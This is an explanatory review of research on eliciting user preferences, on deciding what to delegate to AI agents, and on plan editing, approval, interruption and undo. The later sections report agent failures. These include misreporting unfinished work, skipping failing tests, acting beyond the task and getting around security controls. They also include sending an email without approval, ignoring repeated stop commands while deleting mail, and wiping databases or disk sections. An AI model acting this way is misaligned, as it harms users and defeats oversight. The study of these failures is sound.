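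The subtraction matters because a system may be unsure of an answer only because the user couldn't tell the options apart. If two walls differ by a millimetre, both the system and the householder would be guessing, so the gain is zero. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared information gain with an older measure, volume removal, which often produced pairs that users couldn't tell apart. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. In both tasks where they compared the resulting behaviour, they thought the information-gain version matched their preferences better.

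More recent systems apply the idea to language models. *BED-LLM* (2025) used it to choose questions about taste in films for 200 simulated users, all played by language models. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model simply told to ask good questions. *VISTA* (2026) picks questions that should help predict the particular answers it will need later, instead of trying to learn everything about the user, and it can stop at a different point for each person. For the picture wall, this would mean asking about gaps before asking about favourite films.

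But a system can calculate information gain only for possibilities it has considered. If it hasn't considered that a particular photograph might be unwelcome in a particular place, the calculation won't lead it to ask about the grandmother.

### Treating everything the user does as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the mathematics of comparisons to nearly everything a person does to guide a robot. It treats each of these actions as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. The chance of choosing an option still rises with how much the person likes its result, but the denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula now sums over all the options instead of two.

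| What the householder does | Options the system assumes they had |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two layouts | Those two layouts |
| Arranges the hallway as a demonstration | Every arrangement they could have made |
| Pushes a frame the robot is holding | Every push they could have given it |
| Says "nothing near the window" | Every instruction they might have given |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or letting it carry on |

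The system also has to work out what each option would lead to, such as which layouts have nothing near the window. Considering what else the user could have said helps it interpret instructions sensibly. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

This framework lets a system combine different kinds of evidence and compare how much information each could provide. A choice between two layouts can give at most one bit. Choosing one of the 479,001,600 ways to put twelve photographs in a grid could give almost 29 bits, but only if the user considered every arrangement, which nobody does. The system can also subtract a penalty for the user's time, since arranging a wall takes much longer than choosing between two pictures.

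The framework can go wrong if the system is mistaken about which options the householder had. If it doesn't know that the hallway's low ceiling ruled out a third row, it will conclude that the householder prefers two. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a robot with a bad model of human behaviour may learn a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

Preference reversals are a deeper problem because the framework, though it allows for mistakes, assumes that every choice reflects the same underlying likes and dislikes. Someone who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher seems to prefer each bet to the other. The system can treat one answer as a mistake, but the students' mistakes nearly all went the same way, so asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't cancel them out. The system would need to model how people answer each kind of question.

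### Demonstrate first, compare later

A demonstration can give a system a rough idea of what someone wants, and comparisons can then fill in the details. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) presents DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations to rule out most of the possible goals, then asks the user to compare behaviours that help distinguish between the remaining ones. In numerical experiments, DemPref needed far less data than a standard method that used only comparisons.

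A later paper on the method, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), argues mathematically that demonstrating first is the most efficient order. Jeon and colleagues reached a similar result by letting a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were best while the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later. These results assume that people choose roughly as the formula predicts, but the order makes sense even without that assumption. After copying the hallway, the system can draw the living room with two rows and with three, and one answer from the user will show whether the low ceiling was the reason.

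### Language models as interviewers

Before language models, a system could usually ask only the kinds of question its designers had prepared. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, were among the first to have a language model interview users in ordinary language, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed some participants for up to five minutes, asking yes-or-no questions, asking open questions or giving them made-up examples to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

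Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in every comparison, though the difference for the moral questions could have been due to chance. Across all question types, interviews did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

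A written rule can fail even when the subject is simple. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about ".edu" would have revealed the exception immediately.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. Interviewed people judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. That is reassuring, but the comparison used group averages, so it could miss changes in opposite directions. Writing a paragraph might also have changed people's views.

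### Choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict their later choices. The 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the instructions. With no information about the person, it predicted 65%.

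The difference of three percentage points is small, but two well-chosen choices were enough to match the instructions people wrote themselves. Better instructions were possible. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, another copy of Claude used them to predict 73% of the new choices correctly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. When one method worked better for a person than the other, 56% of people picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

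The test may favour choices, since the AI had to predict more answers to the same kind of question. If people had priced the lotteries in the second half, their earlier choices might have predicted those prices poorly, as they did for the students in 1971.

Abstract questions seem to be an especially weak way to find out what a user wants changed in a result. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with the answers they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in those answers, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features researchers had picked to represent those qualities. Requests about length, however, did track how much weight people gave to length. An agent will therefore probably learn more by asking "Do you want wider gaps?" than "How much do you value elegance?"

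### Agents that ask before acting

Agents need to decide whether to ask, because one that always asks would catch every vague instruction but annoy users who had been clear. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods asked questions about as often but were much worse at judging when one was needed.

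How often an agent asks questions may depend more on the software around the model, called the harness, than on the model. Huang and colleagues tested agents with parts of their instructions missing. When the agents could ask questions, how often they did so varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. A user whose agent never asks anything might therefore do better to change its settings than to wait for a new model.

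Users also have to be able to answer the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about incompletely specified software tasks, rewarding questions that were relevant and answerable. The model was about as successful as GPT-5 but asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Extra questions wasted the user's effort, and the answers could fill the agent's instructions with irrelevant material.

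*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 website tasks. Each request was either in its original wording or reworded by a language model playing one of 44 characters, such as a retired person or a manager in a hurry. The agents completed an average of 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the characters' wording. They could ask the character questions, but they asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and 24% of those were about a requirement the character had left out.

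The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the characters' requests barely changed, going from 43.4% to 42.1%, partly because forgotten requirements weren't the main problem. Of the cases where the rewording lowered the score, 59.9% were ones where the agent acted on what the character asked for but still got something wrong. Only 17.1% came purely from things the character had never mentioned, and asking questions can't fix the other 82.9% if the agent mishandles the answers.

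The scores can also penalise an agent for doing what its user wants. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on tasks such as booking or sending something fell from 58.3% to 47.2% when it had to ask about the original requests, because the simulated user replied with conditions that weren't in the original task. An agent that followed those conditions could fail the test.

### Aporia against Claude Code

Real programmers got more out of questions in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, the April 2026 study of a tool that asks about design choices. Aporia asks five yes-or-no questions at a time and gives arguments for each answer. The 14 programmers extended a website for running academic conferences, for example by deciding who could see each paper's authors and reviews. They used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code, which asks questions only occasionally, for another. Both tools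 ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Afterwards, without looking at the program, they described the rules they thought it followed. Of those rules, 12.1% contradicted what the program did when they had used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open every paper.

People made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of, and one said they would have missed at least five of their decisions without it. The participants did not report significantly more effort or frustration with Aporia, though a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

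The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the questions. Aporia's decision list and tests may also have helped, and participants rated the list slightly higher than the questions. A list could help people remember their design even if they had thought of every decision themselves. The researchers measured whether people understood their programs, which isn't quite the same as whether they got what they wanted.

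Asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they think about the answers, either. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and four found some questions irrelevant. Many said they would want Aporia when they were unsure what they wanted or when the task was critical, and an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals. That seems right, since a question is worth asking if the answer could change the result enough to justify the interruption. An agent about to drill twelve holes should therefore ask more questions than an agent moving pictures on a screen.

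### Which wishes can questions reach?

Questions work best for people who lack the words for what they want. The householder may not know how to describe a row that dips in the middle, but they can choose between drawings of a shallow dip and a deep one.

Questions can also remind people of details they forgot to mention, as they did for the programmers, but the system has to ask about the right detail. Twelve photographs and twelve places make 144 combinations, and nobody would answer a question about each one. The system could ask, "Is there anywhere you would hate to see one of these?", which covers every combination but relies on the householder to think of the grandmother's portrait. Showing a draft and asking what is wrong with it would probably work better, because the householder would see the portrait in the corner.

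People who recognise the right result only when they see it need to see finished layouts, and questions in words won't help them much. Asking them to compare layouts can work, but it is slow. Even with perfect answers, a system would need at least 29 comparisons to single out one order for the twelve photographs, but most householders would be happy with many of the orders. The system should be careful about asking people to explain each choice, since giving reasons can change what they choose.

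If the householder hasn't decided what they want, the system can't find it out by asking. Questions can still help them decide, but their answer will depend partly on which layouts the system shows and how it asks. Tests with simulated users tell us little about this, because researchers usually give the simulated user a complete task or a fixed set of tastes before the conversation starts. A cautious system could ask again the next day in a different form, and hold off drilling if the answer has changed.

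## What do people choose to do themselves, and do they choose well?

People differ widely in how much they delegate to an AI assistant, even when they have the same tasks and tool. It is harder to tell whether they choose well, because someone can have a good reason to do a task themselves even if the assistant would do it equally well.

### Doing or delegating on the same website

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 undergraduates manage a website's posts, users and permissions. Each did the same 16 tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user, in the same order. One group of 23 had only the site's ordinary pages and forms. A group of 25 also had an optional chat assistant that could do the tasks for them. The other 25 had the assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

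| Average per task | No assistant | Assistant optional | Instructions to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

Students told to rely on the assistant clicked much less than either other group. Those who could choose clicked somewhat less than those without an assistant, but that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The differences in time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). Typing requests, waiting for replies and checking the page may have used up the time students saved on clicking. The students were also young and comfortable with computers, and an assistant might save more time for someone who gets lost in menus.

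Among the 50 students with an assistant, differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how many messages they sent it. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all. The instruction to rely on it raised the average only modestly. Dizon and colleagues suggest that people have a fairly stable tendency to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, so this is a guess. The 16 tasks were all small jobs on one website, and differences between tasks would probably have mattered more with a wider range.

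Students sent the assistant about 0.39 messages per task both when deleting something and when looking something up, although the researchers had expected them to avoid it for riskier jobs, especially deletion. They sent 0.35 per task when creating something and 0.25 when changing something, and none of these differences was statistically reliable.

This doesn't show that the students were reckless, because counting messages can't separate careful use from careless use. A careful student might ask the assistant to find a user, check that it has the right person, and then ask it to delete them, which takes two messages, while a careless student might ask for the deletion straight away, which takes one. The careful student would then seem to rely on the assistant more. A student who deleted the wrong user by hand would have sent no messages and would look the most cautious of the three. Dizon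 and colleagues accept that their count can't settle the question. A better test would record what students checked before each deletion and how often they deleted the wrong user. It would also need something at stake, since this website existed only for the experiment.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys cover a much wider range of tasks. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposed that four factors affect whether people want to delegate a task: their motivation to do it, its difficulty, the risk if it goes wrong, and their trust in the machine. The survey collected 992 usable answers about 100 tasks from American crowd workers. Each person rated one task and chose who should do it, on a scale from 1 (the person alone) to 4 (the AI alone). The most common choice was for the person to lead and the AI to help. No task had an average high enough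 to count as a preference for full automation.

Trust was the factor most closely linked to people's choices. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness to delegate at 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would ask someone else to do (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Motivation and risk had no reliable link to willingness after correction for the number of tests.

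Motivation may still decide particular cases. People rated reading bedtime stories to their child 1.8 on the scale and scheduling a business meeting 3.0, though they thought the AI was almost as capable of the first as the second. These averages come from only about five people per task, and people barely agreed with one another. For tasks they would do themselves, agreement was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks people disagreed about most.

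Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked similar questions about agents that could carry out a whole task. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, and each person judged nine of 45 imagined situations, one from each of nine areas of life. In 15% of answers people wanted the agent to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where they rejected automation altogether in 32% of answers.

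Trust again had the strongest link to automation. With the other factors held constant, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more automation. One extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 points less, a small but reliable effect. Worries about privacy had no separate link. This doesn't show that trust causes people to delegate, since someone who likes the idea of handing over a task may also rate the agent more generously.

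Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do the work while they keep the final decision. One respondent wanted the agent to find a time for an appointment but ask for approval before confirming it. However, only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, while 48% asked the AI to perform the task or produce the result. Some people may want to approve an action without thinking to mention it, but we can't tell how many from the descriptions alone.

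### Regret about an email

People may also realize only after an agent has acted that they wanted to approve the action first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that could read and write files and send email from a test account. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
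|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", the regret users feel when an agent makes no mistake but goes beyond what they would have authorised.

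The evidence for regret without error is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers inferred regret from comments and ratings, and the email task had the lowest success rating of the five, so some students may just have disliked the email. The task also told students to have the email sent. One student admitted having asked for this but still thought the agent should have waited, in case they wanted to add or remove something. That student wanted to check the email first to make it better.

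Students generally rated the schedule as successful, but eight were surprised to find that the agent had also saved a file they hadn't asked for.

Pochampally and colleagues also argue that users worry more about irreversible actions that other people can see than about high stakes. Choosing which file to submit caused little concern, even though a wrong choice could have lowered a student's grade. But the agent only named the file and the student submitted it, so the student could still correct a mistake. As the researchers partly concede, the comparison can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the embarrassment of a professor reading a bad email. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the results.

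### Steering a robot arm

Studies of assistive robots test whether people prefer automation when manual control takes real effort. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch objects with a robot arm, in weekly sessions over three weeks. One group steered the robot's hand by commanding each movement and turn. The other group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the robot picked it up. By the end, both groups took about the same time, and the automatic mode needed significantly less effort, but it didn't make people correspondingly more satisfied.

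Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report ratings from what appears to be the same study in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. On a scale from −3 to 3, the manual group rated the robot's effect on their lives at 2.19 and the automatic group at 2.00. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The automatic group scored slightly higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70), which doesn't fit the idea that steering made people prouder of themselves. Each person used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two. In interviews, users said they liked being in charge during manual operation but accepted that they could benefit from automation.

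Satisfaction with the automatic mode depended heavily on how well it worked, falling as the number of clicks rose (a correlation of −0.90). The link was much weaker in the manual group (−0.30). When the automatic mode worked close to its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. People seem to have been less patient with the automatic mode's failures than with their own.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, found that ten people with impaired mobility had no clear preference for automation when a robot fed them fruit. In the least automatic version, users chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should approach their mouth and when. Other versions automated one of these choices. Eight more people who watched videos of the robot online may have leaned towards the least automatic version when they expected frequent errors, but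 the differences weren't statistically significant. Each choice took only one command, so automating it didn't save users much effort.

People seem to like automation more when steering is exhausting. PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* describes a comparison of three ways to control a robot with brain signals. Full automation was the fastest and least tiring, and users rated it the easiest to use. When users managed most of the steps themselves, they got tired and the results were worse. When users and the robot shared the work, they succeeded in 80% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for full automation, and users felt more in control.

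### Three reasons to keep control

People may do a task themselves because they expect a better result, because they value doing it, or because they want to be the one who decides. Each reason calls for a different kind of help from an agent.

| What the householder wants | Why they keep the job | What they could happily delegate |
|---|---|---|
| A better result | They expect to arrange the frames better than the agent would | Everything, if they liked the agent's walls as much as their own |
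| To do the activity | They enjoy an afternoon with a hammer and old photographs | Only the parts they don't enjoy, such as filling old holes |
| To decide | It is their home, and they want to have chosen how it looks | The measuring and drilling, once they have chosen a layout |

The householder can find out which reason matters to them by imagining that the agent would produce exactly the wall of pictures they would have made. If they only want a good wall, they have no reason to do the work themselves. If they enjoy hanging pictures, they would still want to do the hanging, and might not mind following somebody else's plan. If they want to make the decisions, they would still want to choose the layout but might be glad to let the agent drill.

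Most studies of people's choices don't separate these reasons. The mapmakers who made nearly all their edits by hand could have had any of them. Parents probably read bedtime stories themselves because they value reading to their child, and Wheeler and colleagues' question about fulfilment is also mostly about the value of doing an activity. The wish to decide is the hardest to isolate, because people who want to decide usually also think they will decide better.

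*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to isolate the value people place on making a decision for its own sake. One player could choose between two projects or let another player choose. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to pay for, and more effort gave the project a better chance of success. The first player stated the minimum effort they would require from the other player before handing over the choice. At exactly that level, keeping the choice and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

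Each option amounted to a gamble with known chances and payments. Later, the first players priced both gambles with no decision left to keep or give up. Most of them valued the gamble from handing over the decision more highly, so they had demanded a better deal before letting someone else decide. Suppose a player had found the two options equally attractive, but later priced the gamble from keeping control at $10 and the one from handing over at $12. Being in charge must have been worth about $2 to that player.

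Players knew how effort set the chances, so overrating their own skill can't alone explain why they kept control. The comparison assumes that people price gambles the same way they choose between them, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often didn't. The other player was also a person with their own interests. People might pay less to keep a decision from a machine with no such interests, or more if they dislike a machine choosing for them.

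### When is keeping control a mistake?

Users make a mistake by their own standards when they keep control but don't get what they kept it for. Suppose a householder hangs their pictures themselves only to get a better-looking wall. They have wasted an afternoon if they would have preferred the agent's wall after seeing both. But if they hang the pictures because they enjoy it, a slightly worse wall may be acceptable to them.

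People misjudge which way will give the better result. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to rely on it, even though it did better than humans. They also cite a 2019 study that found the opposite bias, in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Ellis and Huang's participants weren't clearly better than chance at picking which way of instructing the AI worked better for them.

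Someone who values the activity can make a different mistake by doing all of it themselves. A person who loves choosing and handling the photographs but hates drilling gains nothing by doing the drilling too. People may also overestimate how much they value the activity. They probably did if they grumble all afternoon and feel no satisfaction afterwards.

Paying to stay in charge can be rational. The player in the example gives up $2 for something they want, much as they might pay for a better view. It becomes a mistake if they wouldn't knowingly pay that much, perhaps because they believe they are buying a better result. It is also a mistake to keep a decision in name only, as the programmer did when they clicked yes to some of Aporia's questions without much thought.

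People can also be wrong about their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson found. A householder hanging pictures may say "I'd do it better" when they really want to choose the arrangement themselves. Evidence that the agent arranges pictures well would disprove the reason they gave, but they could still be right to do it themselves.

Delegating can also be a mistake, as some of the students felt about the email, but people usually see the result and can regret it. Someone who never delegates a task doesn't see what the agent would have done, so they can wrongly keep doing it themselves for years. The householder could check by asking the agent for a layout and comparing it with their own, which they should make first so that they don't fixate on the agent's.

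## How can a user keep control after delegating?

After delegating a task, a user can still edit the agent's plan, approve certain steps, take over midway, correct an intermediate result or undo what the agent has done. Each option shows the user something different, and users can correct only the misunderstandings they can see. For example, someone who reads a plan for hanging twelve photographs may notice that the agent has picked the wrong wall, but the plan may not show where their grandmother's portrait will go.

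### Editing a plan before it runs

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lists its planned steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. Reviewing the plan can help the user catch a wrong method even when the request was clear. For example, someone who asks for a charger for their Microsoft laptop may see that the agent plans to search Amazon, and redirect it to the only shop that officially sells one.

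Twelve people tried the prototype on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium tickets. Seven edited a plan before it ran, usually to add their own preferences, so reading a draft plan can prompt people to mention things they had left out. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't incorporate their changes.

However, a plan can be sensible at every step and still omit something the user cares about. Nothing in "Measure the wall, put the largest picture in the middle, drill the holes" would remind the householder of the portrait. A plan that gave every photograph's position might, but it would take longer to read, and several participants already found the prototype's plans too wordy.

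People also miss mistakes in plans when they can compare them with the written request. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant running GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks. Three of the assistant's plans were faulty. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the task was done correctly.

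| Task | Original plan | Neither | Approving actions | Editing plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
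| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted faulty ones about as often as correct ones. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% trusted a faulty plan and 81% to 97% trusted a correct one. He et al. suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. That is plausible, but nobody tested whether messier plans would have made people more suspicious.

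Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. The assistant usually paid the credit card correctly despite the fault in its plan. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions in one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a user who had forgotten the rule would have thought the plan looked fine.

Editing also made good plans worse, most clearly in the alarm task. Overall, people who could both edit plans and approve actions did about as well as people who could do neither, but they found the work more demanding. Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users who edit them have fewer faults to fix and more often risk making a good plan worse.

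Reviewing a plan also can't catch mistakes the agent makes later. Of 717 cases with a high-quality plan, 235 still went wrong when the agent carried it out. In the Japan travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action helped, but most people still didn't get the right trip.

### What users report when agents go wrong

An approved plan is useful only if the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined complaints from people who had delegated work. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find cases in which an agent did a task in a way the user hadn't expected. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. They sorted the resulting 6,623 failure reports into 23 categories in seven groups.

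| Kind of failure | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from the expected course, such as an approved plan (11.5%) |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting work it hadn't done (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Working on things outside the task (7.5%) |
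| Flattery, overconfidence and similar faults | 6.8% | Sounding surer than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests instead of fixing the program |

These are shares of complaints, mostly from people interested in coding or in running their own models, so they don't show how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures and asked which they had encountered. How commonly users had encountered a failure was unrelated to its share of the Reddit complaints. For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, although this made up only 1.4% of the complaints.

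Users expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These included getting around security controls and taking consequential actions without asking. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only considered it plausible. That may be partly because people can't report failures they never noticed.

Misreporting is especially awkward for users who supervise an agent by reading its updates. One user discovered that an agent hadn't properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Mittal and colleagues recommend that systems show independent evidence, such as screenshots or short replays. They also suggest a rehearsal before important tasks, and progress displays organised around the user's goals rather than long lists of actions. They haven't tested these ideas, but a rehearsal could help the householder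 if it included a picture of the finished wall.

### Approving chosen steps

Requiring approval works best when the user can tell from the request what is at stake, as with a payment or an email. In the OpenClaw study, it would have let the students read the email to their professor before the agent sent it.

The difficulty is choosing which steps need approval. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action by whether it could be reversed. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button can do almost anything, so a language model judges each click. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them thought the system didn't need to ask before adding something to a shopping basket. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.

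Frequent requests also turn approval into a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

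In a more worrying experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the gap between the testers and the automated check is large. Anthropic made the check the default for many Claude Code users in August and announced in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

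The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. A similar check might stop an agent from throwing away the photographs, but it would not flag putting the grandmother in the corner. Users could therefore let software do much of the checking for danger and focus on decisions that depend on their own wishes.

Approving every step can take more attention than doing the task. Someone moving picture frames by hand knows what they have just done and why, and sees the effect of each move. If they instead have to approve twelve holes one at a time, such as one 152 centimetres up and 87 from the left, they must work out which picture each hole is for, imagine the result, and then return to whatever they were doing. One Reddit user complained that "babysitting" an agent took several times longer than doing the work themselves.

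### Taking over midway

In Magentic-UI, the user can watch the agent's web browser, pause the agent, take over the browser and hand control back. This lets the user catch misunderstandings that become visible while the agent works. One participant saw the agent choose Monday prices after being told to use a weekend. Another saw it assume, while looking up aquarium prices, that they didn't live in Washington state. The agent hadn't been told where this participant lived, but the participant could correct the wrong guess because they saw the agent act on it.

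Most people delegate so that they can attend to other things, which means they miss some of what the agent does. Four participants wanted to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there. Users who do notice a problem may not intervene. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The agent can also hand a step to the user when it gets stuck. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had a human-written guide to each question, the share answered correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, and the simulated user supplied the final answer on 18%. Because the questions had fixed answers, the test shows that a knowledgeable helper can improve accuracy, but not whether taking over gets people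 closer to what they want.

Experienced users seem to rely more on interrupting the agent and less on approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this pattern in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because they may attempt harder tasks, and someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting.

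Interrupting also requires a stop command that works and enough time to use it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, counting chatbots and voice assistants as agents. In one, a director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer, by which time it had deleted more than 200 messages. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

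### Correcting an intermediate result

A user who checks a partial result can catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan. The researcher can assign each step to themselves or the agent, stop after any step, and edit its output. For example, they can remove irrelevant papers from a search and add ones the agent missed before the agent summarises the papers. If they change a step substantially, the system rewrites the later steps to match.

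Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chatbot with the same underlying agent for another. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot. They found neither system significantly easier to use, nor its results significantly more useful. They spent 34% of the Cocoa session passively inspecting output, compared with 54% of the chatbot session. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and deleted about 16% of the items the agent found.

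The shared plan made people feel more able to direct the agent, but there is no evidence that it improved their results. The chatbot had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the benefit of editing plans from the benefit of editing results.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially strategic decisions, close reading and working out what was new about an idea. Seeing early results also changed what they wanted to explore, which a plan approved at the start couldn't have allowed for.

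This is probably the best point to catch the mistake with the grandmother's portrait. If the agent shows a layout before drilling, the householder can see the portrait in the corner and move it. But people notice a bad item more easily than a missing one. A researcher can delete an irrelevant paper at a glance but may not realise that an important one is missing. Some problems, such as evening glare on the glass, appear only in the finished work.

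### Why undo depends on the action

Undo lets users reverse any misunderstanding they recognise in the finished result, even if they couldn't have described it beforehand. But it works only for actions that can be reversed, such as moving a paper shape taped to a wall, and not for actions like drilling a hole in the wall.

Similarly, moving a file to the recycle bin keeps a copy, while erasing it may not. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was supposed to clear temporary files from one project but erased an entire section of the user's disk. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

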